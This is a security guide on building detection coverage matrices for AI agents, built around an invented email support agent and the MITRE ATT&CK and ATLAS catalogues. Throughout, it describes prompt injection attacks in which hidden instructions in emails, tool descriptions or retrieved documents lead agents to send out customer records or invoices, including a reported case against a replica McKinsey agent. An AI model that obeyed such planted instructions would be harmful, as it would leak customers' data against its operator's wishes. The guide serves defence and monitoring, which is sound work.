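# Building a detection coverage matrix for AI systems

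## What a detection coverage matrix is

A detection coverage matrix is a table that a security team uses to work out whether it would notice an attack. Each row names something an attacker might try to achieve, and the columns list the logs and alerts that would reveal it, along with a score. To fill in a row, the team has to work out who would find out if an attacker did this to its system today, and from which record.

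The method comes from the defence of ordinary computer networks. Teams there compare their monitoring with a published catalogue of attacker behaviour and look for the places where they have no defence or no view, an exercise that Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, call a defensive gap assessment. AI systems need the same exercise, though some of the answers come out differently for them. An empty matrix, cut down to three rows, looks like this:

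| Tactic | Log source | Queryable | Alert | Detection score | Prevention score | Gap owner | Date last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | | | | | | | |
| Collection | | | | | | | |
| Exfiltration | | | | | | | |

The tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting in (initial access) or carrying data out (exfiltration). The log source is the system that would record the attempt, such as the identity provider that handles staff logins. A log is queryable if it contains the fields the people on duty need and they can search it quickly enough during an incident. The "alert" entry is the name of any detection rule that applies. A detection rule is a stored search or test that raises an alert when logged events match it.

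The detection score rates how likely a person or process responsible for responding is to be alerted to the attack in time to act, so evidence found in a log three months later does not count. The prevention score has its own column because a control can stop an attack without anyone learning that it happened. The gap owner is a named person with the authority to close the gap or accept its risk. The last column gives the date of the most recent test, in which someone staged the attack harmlessly and with permission to see whether anyone would notice.

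Even the empty table has some use, because a team that cannot name a log source for a row has found a gap before scoring anything.

### From event to response

Suppose someone logs in to an employee's account at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff. The identity provider records this event in its log, with the account, the time and the network address. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects that record along with millions of others. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. A detection rule in the SIEM compares the login with the account's usual pattern and raises an alert. An analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates alerts, opens the alert, telephones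 the employee and locks the account.

Detection happens only at the end of that path, when the analyst learns of the login. Any earlier step can fail while the others appear to work. The Australian guidance describes an organisation that forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, which control who may log in to what. The SIEM and its rules work, but nobody can see what happens on the other two servers. Mitropoulos, in *You Can't Detect What You Can't See*, describes a client who complained that his team had missed activity on machines whose logs the client had never sent.

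A log can also arrive but lack the necessary field. Mitropoulos once watched a fellow analyst spend hours searching web proxy logs for file hashes, the short codes that identify a file. Those logs record the sites that staff visit and do not contain file hashes. The right data may also arrive with no rule to test it. Google Cloud's *Understand threat coverage with the MITRE ATT&CK matrix*, which documents a commercial SIEM, tells users to look for entries that show "0 rules" beside a list of available logs, because a new rule could close those gaps.

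If the rules raise too many false alarms, the analysts who review them get tired and miss real attacks or get to them late, a problem that the Australian Signals Directorate calls alert fatigue. Its guidance also warns that rules can be too insensitive, so that real attacks raise no alert. Staff who have come to rely on the alerts may then assume that no attack is happening.

The matrix has separate columns for the log source, the ability to search it and the alert because a gap in each needs a different repair, usually by different people. A single column marked "covered" would hide which repair a row needs.

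### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Security teams describe attacks largely in terms from MITRE, an American organisation that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". For example, credential access, which means stealing account names and passwords, is a tactic, and copying them out of a computer's operating system is a technique for it. A procedure is the specific form that an attacker gave to a technique, such as using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to get inside the process that holds login secrets and read its memory. Many procedures differ only in trivial ways, such as a file name. An implementation is a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique, so a rule that catches one implementation may miss another.

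ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against ordinary computer systems. MITRE draws it mainly from published reports of real intrusions. According to Strom and colleagues, the catalogue grew out of a research project in which one team imitated known attackers inside a live, heavily monitored part of MITRE's own network while another team tried to detect them. The researchers judged their success mainly by the question "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?", and they needed an agreed list of behaviours to answer it. MITRE made the first version in 2013 and released it to the public in 2015. The tactics have no fixed order and need not all occur in one intrusion, so the rows of a matrix are not a sequence that every attack must follow.

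ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in the same form as ATT&CK. MITRE (2023) describes it as a complement to ATT&CK, based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security researchers. Most of the tactics in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), such as exfiltration, refer to an ATT&CK counterpart. AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gains the ability to send inputs to a model, does not. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a second catalogue is needed because the older security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the routes that AI opens to an attacker.

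Strom and colleagues are firm that neither catalogue is a checklist to complete. Their example is ipconfig, a Windows program that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to find out where they are on a network, but technicians also run it constantly. An alert on every use would overwhelm analysts, so a searchable record of its use may be enough coverage. Yet an intruder can get the same information through PowerShell without running ipconfig, and that record would miss it. Strom and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims coverage should be able to explain which procedures the claim includes. A matrix cell that contains only "yes" therefore has too little detail to rely on.

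### The support agent

The example throughout is an invented support agent that answers customer email for a company that sells to the public. The agent handles 800 messages a day; this and all other figures for it are illustrative. When a customer writes that an invoice is wrong, the agent reads the message, finds the company's refund policy, looks up the customer's account and sends a reply, normally without an employee taking part.

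The system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An outside vendor owns the model and runs it on its own machines. Every request and reply passes through a model gateway, a relay that the company controls. The text sent to the model is called the prompt. The support agent's prompt contains the company's standing instructions ("be polite, never promise a refund above the limit") followed by the customer's email.

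The prompt also contains passages from company documents. The model wasn't trained on the refund policy, so the surrounding software searches the document store for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt, a step called retrieval.

A model on its own only produces text. To let it do things, developers give it a list of functions and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, known as a tool call, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the next prompt. An agent is a model that works through a task by choosing its own tool calls. The support agent's relevant tools let it query the customer database and send mail. It does both under its own account, which the company has authorised for exactly those purposes.

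Real systems have a similar structure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Copilot Studio Story* describes a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents. The agent monitors an inbox, looks up the customer's previous engagements and emails the consultant best suited to the request.

### What is different for the person watching

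Anyone can email the support agent, and the email goes into the prompt. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model reads text containing hidden instructions and follows them against its operator's wishes. MITRE separates direct injection, where the attacker is the model's user, from indirect injection, where the instructions arrive through another source, such as a web page or a database.

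Prompt injection has no simple fix. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, language models inherently do not distinguish between instructions and data. The centre suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that someone without those privileges can manipulate into acting on their behalf.

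Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes this kind of attack on an agent very close to the invented one, a replica of the McKinsey agent. The researchers had already induced the replica to email them the names of its tools and documents. They then sent it a message with instructions to read one of those documents, a list of account owners, and reply with the contents, which it did. Another message told it to use its connection to the customer database, and it replied with dozens of customer records. No employee clicked on anything. Microsoft issued a fix in April 2025, about two months after Zenity Labs reported the flaw. Those messages no longer work, though the researchers say others still will. Because the replica was a slimmed-down copy with test data, the test shows that the attack was possible but not how often anyone has tried it.

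In the same attack, an administrative log, which records who did what, would show the SOC three events: an email arrived at the support address, the agent's account queried the customer database, and the agent's account replied to the sender. The log would show three very similar events for each of the other 799 messages that day. The account was genuine and had permission for every step. Only the wording of the incoming email and the contents of the reply distinguish the theft from ordinary work, and those appear only in a content log, which records what passed through the system.

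The text that reveals the attack may not come from a customer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a finance team's agent that uses an outside company's tool to check suppliers' bank details. The agent decides how to use the tool by reading the tool maker's description of it. Someone at the maker's end adds hidden instructions to that description, telling the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the next request. When an employee later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent answers it and, in the same request, sends the summary to the attacker. It reads the invoices with the employee's permissions and sends the summary to a server that the company approved long before. Microsoft concludes that under default settings no alert may fire. It names no victim and sells the products it recommends as the remedy, but its reasoning doesn't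 depend on a real victim or on those products.

Ordinary network defence has a version of this problem. Strom and colleagues point out that using a valid account is rarely grounds for an alert by itself, because people use valid accounts all day. An attacker with a stolen password often has to log in from an unfamiliar place, as in the three o'clock login, but a hijacked agent works from its usual server, at its usual hours and through its usual account.

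Administrative logs can still help. If an ordinary customer email leads the support agent to read one customer's record, a query that returns forty (again an illustrative number) should stand out, provided the database logs row counts and somebody has written a rule to flag unusual ones. For what these logs miss, defenders need the text itself. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the centre advises logging generously, up to the model's full input and output, along with any tool calls. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to establish ongoing visibility of their agents.

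### The order of work

The team building the matrix first separates detection from prevention, since a filter that blocks attacks without alerting anyone can be mistaken for detection. It then chooses the tactics that will form the rows. It has to do this before looking at its existing alerts, because otherwise it will tend to list the attacks it already has rules for. Next, it lists what the AI system records and tests whether the people on duty could search those records during an incident. Finally, it matches existing alerts to tactics and scores each row.

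At this stage the scores are still opinions, so the team checks them against staged attacks and past incidents, corrects any that are wrong, and assigns each remaining gap to a named owner. For the support agent's exfiltration row, the owner is the person accountable if an email asks for forty customer records and the agent sends them.

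## Why blocking an attack is not the same as noticing it

Prevention and detection can each happen without the other, so an attempted attack can end in four ways.

| | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | No data lost, and the SOC can look for further attempts | No data lost, and the attacker can keep trying |
| Successful | Data lost, but the SOC can limit the damage | Data lost, and the theft can continue |

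### Four outcomes of one email

Suppose an attacker emails the support agent about a wrong invoice. Below the question, the attacker adds instructions in white text on a white background, telling the agent to look up forty customers and put their names and addresses in its reply.

In the best case, a guardrail at the model gateway detects the hidden instruction and withholds the email from the model, which prevents the theft of forty records. The gateway records the sender, the text and the rule that matched, and a detection rule in the SIEM raises an alert. An analyst opens the alert, searches for other mail from the same sender and finds that an earlier version got through the day before and led to a theft the company had missed.

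If the guardrail blocks this email but nobody has written the detection rule, the customers' data is as safe from the email as it would be with the rule. But the SOC doesn't learn of the attempt, because the record of the block stays in a vendor's dashboard that it never opens. The attacker can infer that the attempt failed from the company's reply that it could not process the message.

The guardrail may also miss the wording of an attack, and the agent then queries forty records and emails them to the attacker. If a detection rule checks how many rows each query returns, the SOC gets an alert. The data has gone, but the analyst can suspend the agent's account before it sends another forty, and the company can warn the people affected.

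Without that rule, the reply goes out as one of the day's 800. The company may learn of the theft from an angry customer months later, or never. That day, the SOC can't tell the theft from an attack that was silently blocked, because neither triggers an alert.

### When a block counts as detection

A block counts as detection if it leaves a record that identifies the attempt and if an alert based on that record reaches a responder in time to act. Several common controls fail this test unless the team does extra work.

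A model's refusal is the hardest block to use as evidence of an attack. The refusal is ordinary text, so the gateway logs it like any other reply, and another program has to read it and label it as a refusal. Often the model ignores the instruction hidden in the incoming email and answers the question about the invoice without refusing anything, so the only evidence of the attack is in the email.

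A guardrail can block an attack without anyone finding out. People can mistake it for detection because it has to recognise something to block it, but that recognition happens inside the software. Some guardrails remove only the suspicious passage and pass on the rest, so even the finished conversation looks normal.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can run code without reaching other systems. The company might use one if it let the support agent run code to read customers' spreadsheets. When malicious code in the sandbox tries to contact an outside server, the connection fails, and the log may show only a network error like hundreds of others.

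A permission limit has a similar weakness. If the agent tries to read the payroll table, the database blocks the request and probably logs it, but faulty settings also cause blocked requests all day. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given period, often exists to control costs, so its warnings may go to engineers, who see heavy traffic and raise the limit.

| Control | Record it must leave | Alert it must raise |
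|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The email, the reply and a label marking the reply as a refusal | On a refusal to disclose other customers' data, or on several refusals to one sender |
| Guardrail | The sender, the text it stopped or changed, and the rule that matched | On a match that ordinary mail never causes, or on repeated matches from one sender |
| Sandbox | The forbidden action, the code that tried it and the email that led to the code | On any attempt to reach an outside address |
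| Permission limit | The refused request, its arguments and the email that led to it | On a request for data that the agent's work never requires |
| Rate limit | The sender or account that reached the limit, and the content of its requests | On one sender reaching the limit, with a copy to the SOC |

### What a silent block costs

An attacker who meets a silent block can change the wording and try again. Suppose the guardrail stops 95% of attempts (an illustrative figure) and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is then

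1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to 64% for twenty attempts and 92% for fifty. Fifty emails spread over a week would make up less than 1% of the support agent's mail.

Suppose the guardrail stays the same, but an analyst notices half of the blocked attempts (also an illustrative figure) and shuts the attacker out after noticing one. Each attempt then has a 0.05 probability of getting through and a 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, probability of getting the attacker shut out. The chance that the attacker gets through first is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475), or just under 10%, however many emails the attacker is willing to send.

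Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from each reply, and one whom the analyst shuts out can come back from a new address. Both make the company's true odds worse than these odds, but an alert still gives the company a chance to interrupt attempts that would otherwise continue until one worked.

Noticing an early attempt can also give a company time to prepare for the next one. Zenity Labs' researchers, for example, got the McKinsey replica to list its tools before they asked it for customer records.

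If a control blocks attacks without reporting them, it can stop working without anyone noticing. If a guardrail usually records forty blocks a week (again illustrative) and the count drops to zero after a software update, someone who sees the change can ask why. If nobody sees the count, the guardrail may stay broken until a theft is discovered.

### The case for prevention

For some attacks, prevention is a better use of resources than detection. The support agent might take twenty seconds (illustrative) to read an email, query the database and reply. The company can't count on an analyst to open an alert that quickly, and nobody can recall an email from a stranger's inbox. If the company limits the agent to the record of the customer who wrote in, the theft of forty records fails immediately, even when no analyst is on duty. A company that could make only one improvement to its exfiltration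 row would probably do best to choose that limit.

Detection also takes ongoing work. A public email address can attract many crude attempts, and alerting on every one would soon cause alert fatigue. It makes more sense to record every block and alert on only a few, such as the third block from one sender in a day.

Prevention still needs its own column, because a decision to rely on it should be visible to the people it affects. Strong prevention with no detection can be a reasonable choice for a row, but if the control fails, nobody will know. A single combined score could give that row the same middling mark as one with a weak filter and an unreliable alert, although the two rows need different fixes.

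One control can count in both the blocking and detection columns. Suppose the mail system holds any reply that contains more than one customer's details until an employee has checked it. The hold stops the theft, and it also gets the attack noticed if the employee knows to report suspicious replies to the SOC. The team should still score the two effects separately, because the employee might reject the reply as a mistake and tell no one.

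### How established schemes keep the two apart

The American standards agency NIST (2024) makes the same division in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. The framework sorts the results an organisation should aim for into six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Protect covers safeguards, such as access control, that make attacks less likely or less harmful, while Detect covers promptly finding and analysing possible attacks.

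NIST lists generating log records and making them available for monitoring under Protect, along with preventing unauthorised software from running. Detect includes monitoring, analysis and passing information about adverse events to "authorized staff and tools". A company that logs every block but never examines the logs has therefore done part of Protect but hasn't started on Detect. NIST doesn't rank one above the other, and says that work on both should happen continuously.

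MITRE distinguishes between blocking and detecting attacks when it tests commercial security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations programme. In the 2025 round, it imitated a financially motivated criminal group and a state-sponsored espionage group (MITRE, 2025). *Achieving 100% Protections in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Round 7*, by AhnLab, one of the eleven participating companies, describes separate tests for detection and protection.

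In the detection test, the products could not block anything, so each imitated attack ran to the end. MITRE then graded the evidence that a product gave for each small step. The lowest grade, None, meant that the evidence did not meet the criteria. General meant that the product had identified the malicious event but had not explained it. Tactic meant that it had also given the attacker's purpose, and Technique meant that it had given both the purpose and the method. A product passed the protection test only if it blocked the attack before the attack did damage.

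MITRE had good reason to switch blocking off. If a product stops the first step of an attack, the later steps never happen, and nobody finds out whether the product would have noticed them. Similarly, as long as the support agent's guardrail stops every test email, the team can't learn whether the rule on database row counts works.

MITRE also mixed harmless activity into both tests, to catch products that flag or block everything. AhnLab reports that it blocked every attack and no harmless events in the protection test, a result it features in the title of its account. It also reports that its accuracy on harmless events in the detection test was about 90%.

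According to ESET, another participant, MITRE had already stopped counting telemetry, the raw record of an event, as detection in the 2024 round. That change brings the test closer to the standard used in a detection coverage matrix.

The scores deserve some caution. Techzine points out that two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack activity in 2024, whereas the 2025 average was almost 100% after the weaker participants had left. It therefore doubts that the test is hard enough. Even if the test is too easy, the case for two separate tests still holds. The design may also change, since MITRE has announced a "unified scoring framework" for 2026.

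*The AI Defense Matrix*, a newer scheme by Zeltser and Yu, applies NIST's division to AI systems. It lists eight kinds of AI asset against the six NIST Functions. Writing for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser traces the idea to a 2026 trade conference where many vendors claimed to secure AI and he could not tell which pitches matched controls he needed.

The Runtime AI Data row, which includes prompts and retrieved documents, is the closest match to the support agent's problems. Zeltser and Yu put defences against prompt injection in its Protect cell, and the detection of unusual prompts and jailbreak attempts, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions, in its Detect cell. A company that buys an injection filter can therefore fill in the Protect cell and see that the Detect cell is still empty.

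Zeltser and Yu's grid cannot replace a detection coverage matrix, because its rows are assets rather than attackers' tactics. A team marks each cell as covered, partial or absent based on its processes and tools, so it can mark a cell covered without knowing whether anyone would notice customer records leaving by email. The Detect cell for the software that runs agents includes prompt-injection testing, which can find a weakness before an attacker does but doesn't alert anyone to a real attack. Zeltser wrote for SANS that he and Yu were unsure they had grouped the assets correctly, and asked readers for corrections.

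The two men also keep a catalogue of products, sorted by the cells they cover. Zeltser counted 239 products, many of which appear in several cells, giving 312 entries under Protect and 302 under Detect. Only nine products offer anything under Respond. He cites Yu's explanation that protection relies heavily on technology, while detection, response and recovery depend increasingly on people. The catalogue records what products are supposed to do, so it isn't evidence of how well they do it.

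### How often companies block, log and notice attacks

Picus Security, which sells attack simulation software, publishes separate rates for how often its clients' defences prevent attacks, log them and raise alerts. Picus's 2026 Blue Report covers more than 338 million simulations run in clients' live systems during the first half of the year, according to Security Arsenal. SecurityBrief reports that the clients logged 58% of the simulated attacks and raised alerts for 14%. If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, about three-quarters of the logged attacks raised no alert.

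Some of those alerts may have been missing because existing detection rules performed poorly. SecurityBrief reports that performance issues made up 49% of the rule problems Picus found, up from 24% in the previous report.

Prevention varied widely with the type of attack. The clients' controls blocked only 1% of attempts to tamper with a computer's record of typed commands, which destroys evidence an analyst would need. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files for payment. Among the ten ransomware families that controls stopped least often, the average prevention score fell from about 44% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. The article notes that controls can degrade as their settings drift.

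The 2025 edition gives a rough estimate of how common silent blocks are. Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* reports that, across more than 160 million simulations, defences prevented 62% of attacks, while fewer than one in seven triggered an alert. If both rates describe the same simulations, at least 47% of attacks were blocked with no alert, even if every alert concerned a blocked attack. That would make the silent block the most common of the four outcomes. The same edition put the prevention rate for data theft at 3%, so the clients' controls rarely stopped the kind of irreversible loss that matters most to prevent.

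These numbers come from Picus, a vendor that benefits when companies worry about untested defences. Its clients are a self-selected group, and the overall rates depend on which attacks those clients simulate. The techniques and malware named in these accounts target ordinary computers, so a team should not copy the percentages into the matrix rows for its support agent.

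## Choosing which tactics go in the matrix

The matrix needs rows from both ATLAS and ATT&CK. ATLAS covers attacks on the model and the agent, while ATT&CK covers attacks on the accounts, machines and cloud services around them. For example, an attacker who wants the support agent's customer records can email the agent hidden instructions, or bypass it and steal an administrator's password for the customer database.

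A matrix built only from ATLAS would leave out most conventional attacks. For example, MITRE (2026) groups the conventional ways of stealing data into one ATLAS technique, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, and refers readers to ATT&CK for the details.

A matrix built on ATT&CK alone would leave out much of what is new about agents, although MITRE has begun to add it. One ATT&CK entry, republished by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, mentions attackers who use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announces more AI-focused techniques. But ATT&CK still has no tactic equivalent to AI Model Access.

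Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, also uses both ATLAS and ATT&CK. Its AI-related detection rules have ATLAS labels alongside the ATT&CK labels its analysts already knew (Crone, 2026, *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS*).

### Merging the two lists

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise section, which covers company computers, networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (narrower forms of a technique).

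ATLAS had 16 tactics in August 2026. It is smaller than ATT&CK but changes faster. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for the November release. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a team should check MITRE's pages for the latest count.

MITRE gives the identification number of an ATT&CK counterpart for 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. The team makes one row for each matching pair and one for each tactic without a match, which reduces 31 entries to 17 rows.

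| Where the tactic appears | Tactics | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Both catalogues, under the same name | Reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration, impact | 13 |
| Both catalogues, under different names | Stealth (ATT&CK), which ATLAS calls Defense Evasion | 1 |
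| ATLAS only | AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging | 2 |
| ATT&CK only | Defense Impairment | 1 |

The two catalogues can define a shared tactic differently. MITRE describes exfiltration in ATLAS as stealing AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, or other information about the AI system. Customer records are neither, so the support agent's exfiltration row needs a definition that covers any data the attacker takes.

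Some techniques also appear in both catalogues. One is Valid Accounts, the use of stolen logins, whose ATLAS entry gives the ATT&CK number. The team should list it once.

### How detailed the rows should be

A matrix with one row per tactic fits on a page, and a small team can test it, but a single score has to represent very different attacks. One ATLAS technique for exfiltration is Extract AI Model, in which an attacker queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers to train a copy. Another is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the agent's own tools send the data out, as when the support agent emails forty customer records to a stranger. Copying a model takes many requests, so a count of requests per sender might reveal it, but stealing forty records can take one email, which would barely change that count.

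One row per technique would separate these attacks, but the 227 techniques in ATT&CK and 84 in ATLAS would make 311 rows, minus the few that appear in both. If each staged attack takes half a day to prepare and run (an illustrative figure), 300 of them would take 150 working days, or about seven months. MITRE would update ATLAS about seven times during that period. Even technique rows can be too coarse, because one technique can be implemented in several ways.

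The most practical choice is to give each tactic a row and list a few named techniques beneath it. The team tests those techniques, and anyone reading the row's score can see which attacks it refers to.

### Choosing the techniques

The team should first ask whether an attacker could try a technique on this system. For the support agent, the team should start with techniques that use its email, document search or database access. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, includes a similar scenario in which an attacker tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data and send emails.

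MITRE labels each ATLAS technique with the kinds of system it applies to, which helps shorten the list. Evade AI Model, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misidentifies it, applies only to predictive AI, such as a program that classifies files as safe or malicious. The support agent's team can leave it out. But the labels aren't enough to decide every case. Training Data Poisoning applies to predictive, generative and agentic AI, but the company doesn't train the model behind its support agent, so the vendor would have to watch for that attack.

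Technique maturity can then help the team decide which of the remaining techniques to test first. It is a label for the strength of the evidence that a technique works, and MITRE defines three levels:

| Maturity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in research |
| Demonstrated | The technique has worked in an authorised attack exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
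| Realized | An attacker has used the technique in a real incident |

The ATLAS website has a filter for these levels. Among the techniques that could affect the support agent, the team should normally start with those marked Realized. The team can probably leave Agentic Resource Consumption until later, because MITRE rates it only Feasible. In that technique, an attacker runs up the company's bill by giving the agent pointless work, such as translating a paragraph into fifty languages.

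Maturity doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique. A single incident can justify the Realized label, and a technique may stay at Demonstrated because its victims never noticed the attack. Maturity also doesn't measure a system's exposure. Evade AI Model is Realized, so a team that filtered by maturity alone would spend time on an attack that doesn't apply to its agent.

The catalogues may also omit an attack that matters. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared 16 AI security frameworks, including ATLAS, with a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems and found five that no framework covered. The researchers used generative AI to help draw up the list, so their exact scores deserve caution. A team that knows of an attack missing from both catalogues should add it to the matrix.

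### Attacks that happen out of sight

Attackers do some of their work entirely outside the defender's systems, where the defender's logs can't record it. If a tactic consists only of such work, its row in the matrix is unobservable.

In Expel's account of its own service, Crone wrote in August 2026 that the company covered 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics, leaving out Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging. She calls these "structural zeros" because, she says, attackers do this work on their own side before they touch the victim's systems. She concludes that no SOC could detect it from the customer's environment.

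Expel published the count the same month it launched a service for monitoring AI systems, and it had an interest in presenting the missing tactics as impossible to cover. The count is also a poor measure of quality, since a tactic with one weak detection rule could count the same as one with fifty good rules.

Crone's explanation holds for much of what attackers do under the three tactics, but not for everything in any one of them. It holds when an attacker reads the company's public documentation or trains a model on a private machine, because the SOC then has nothing to search.

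Reconnaissance includes Active Scanning, in which the attacker probes the victim's systems directly. MITRE rates the technique Realized and gives the example of an attacker who emails an organisation's service addresses and studies the replies for signs that an AI agent is answering. If someone did this to the support agent, the mail server could log the message and the model gateway could log the resulting request.

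AI Attack Staging, the preparation of an attack on a particular model, can also leave traces. An attacker may build a copy of a private model by repeatedly querying its API. MITRE notes that an attacker who refines malicious inputs through repeated queries may be using an API that the victim monitors. An attacker who only wants to check that an attack works may need very few queries, or none if they have an offline copy, and MITRE warns that this may be hard to detect.

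Even resource development can sometimes leave a record. When an attacker downloads a dataset or model from a server the victim controls, the victim may have some information about who took it.

These traces may not be enough for detection. If an attacker emails a question about opening hours to find out whether a machine replies, the email looks like any customer's. A low detection score may therefore be right for reconnaissance, but the team should not mark the whole row unobservable.

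Who can see an attacker's activity also depends on whose API the attacker uses. Someone planning to attack the support agent could open an account with the same vendor and practise on the same model, and only the vendor would have those logs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their users had applied AI to all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, including reconnaissance, so a model vendor may hold evidence of preparations that the intended victim can't see. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study can't show how common each tactic is.

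The team should therefore decide technique by technique, and mark a row unobservable only if every technique it has chosen for that row happens elsewhere. An unobservable row should stay in the matrix, because prevention may still be possible. For example, attackers look for agent configuration files that a company has left public, which can contain instructions, lists of tools and passwords. The company can remove those files without knowing who is looking for them.

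### Recording the catalogue version

A score can become misleading when MITRE reorganises a catalogue, even if the system and its attackers have not changed. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes the largest recent example, version 19 of ATT&CK, which was released on 28 April and split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* explains that Stealth covers attackers who blend in while the security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers those who interfere with the defences, for instance by disabling tools or deleting logs. Some techniques belong to both.

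Suppose the support agent's old Defense Evasion row had a good score because the SOC received an alert whenever an email contained hidden text. That alert belongs under Stealth. Switching off the gateway's content log belongs under Defense Impairment, and the alert doesn't show that anyone would notice an intruder doing that. If the team copied the old score into both new rows, it would claim coverage it had never tested. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) notes that adversaries didn't change their behavior on the day of the release.

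The mistake can go unnoticed because Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identification number, TA0005. A script that matches rows by number would move the old score to Stealth without an error. The July 2026 release of ATLAS still calls its counterpart to TA0005 Defense Evasion.

MITRE also withdrew the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) and renumbered its sub-techniques. A Palo Alto Networks guide uses the old number, T1562.008, for switching off cloud logging. MITRE has published a conversion table for the changes.

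A company's software may force it to change ATT&CK versions before its matrix requires the change. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, documentation for a commercial security product, says users can no longer assign a custom rule to a tactic or technique from version 18 or earlier.

The team should write the version of each catalogue at the top of the matrix, such as "ATT&CK v20.1, ATLAS 2026.07", and give each technique's number as well as its name, because names can change. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. According to MITRE's *Version History* (2026), when the number after the point in an ATT&CK version changes, the update usually contains corrections rather than new content. When the number before the point changes, the team should check which rows need new scores.

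### Six rows for the support agent

A full matrix for the support agent would have all 17 rows. Six are enough to follow the method through the remaining steps:

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Techniques named beneath the row | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Emails the agent hidden instructions | LLM Prompt Injection | ATLAS |
| Persistence | Hides instructions in the refund policy, which the agent retrieves again and again | AI Agent Context Poisoning | ATLAS |
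| Credential access | Gets the agent to search company documents for passwords | RAG Credential Harvesting (RAG is a common name for retrieval) | ATLAS |
| Exfiltration | Gets the agent to email out forty customers' records | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | ATLAS |
| Defense impairment | Uses a stolen administrator's account to switch off the gateway's content log | Disabling or modifying cloud logging (formerly T1562.008) | ATT&CK |
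| Resource development (unobservable) | Registers a mail domain and obtains a model to help write the emails | Acquire Infrastructure, Obtain Capabilities | Both |

Placing prompt injection in the initial access row is a judgement. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes the technique as a possible way into a model, but insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, lists it under Execution. Initial access is reasonable for the support agent because a stranger first gains influence over the system through the email. The team should record the choice so that nobody later counts the same alert as coverage of both tactics.

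The poisoned refund policy is also a prompt injection, though an indirect one. It needs its own row because blocking the attacker's email address would not remove the instructions, which would keep reappearing in the prompt until someone found and corrected the document.

The defense impairment row affects how far the team can trust the other rows. If an intruder switches off the content log, the SOC loses the main evidence for the initial access and exfiltration rows.

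## Listing what an AI system records

The team needs to name a log source for each of the support agent's rows except resource development, which the team can't observe. A good way to find the sources is to follow one customer's email through the agent and note what each system along the way records. The list should describe what those systems record today, because many products record prompts only after someone changes a setting.

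### One email's path through the agent

The email passes from the company's mail system to the application, which runs the agent and signs in to other systems through the identity provider. The email then goes through the guardrail, retrieval and the model gateway, and any tool calls go to the customer database or the mail system. All of this happens on servers and networks that have their own logs.

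| Log source | What it records | Fields an investigator needs | Rows it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Logins and changes to permissions | Time, user or agent identity, network address | Defense impairment |
| Application | Each email's arrival and the agent's steps in answering it | Time, sender, agent identity, session identifier | Initial access, exfiltration |
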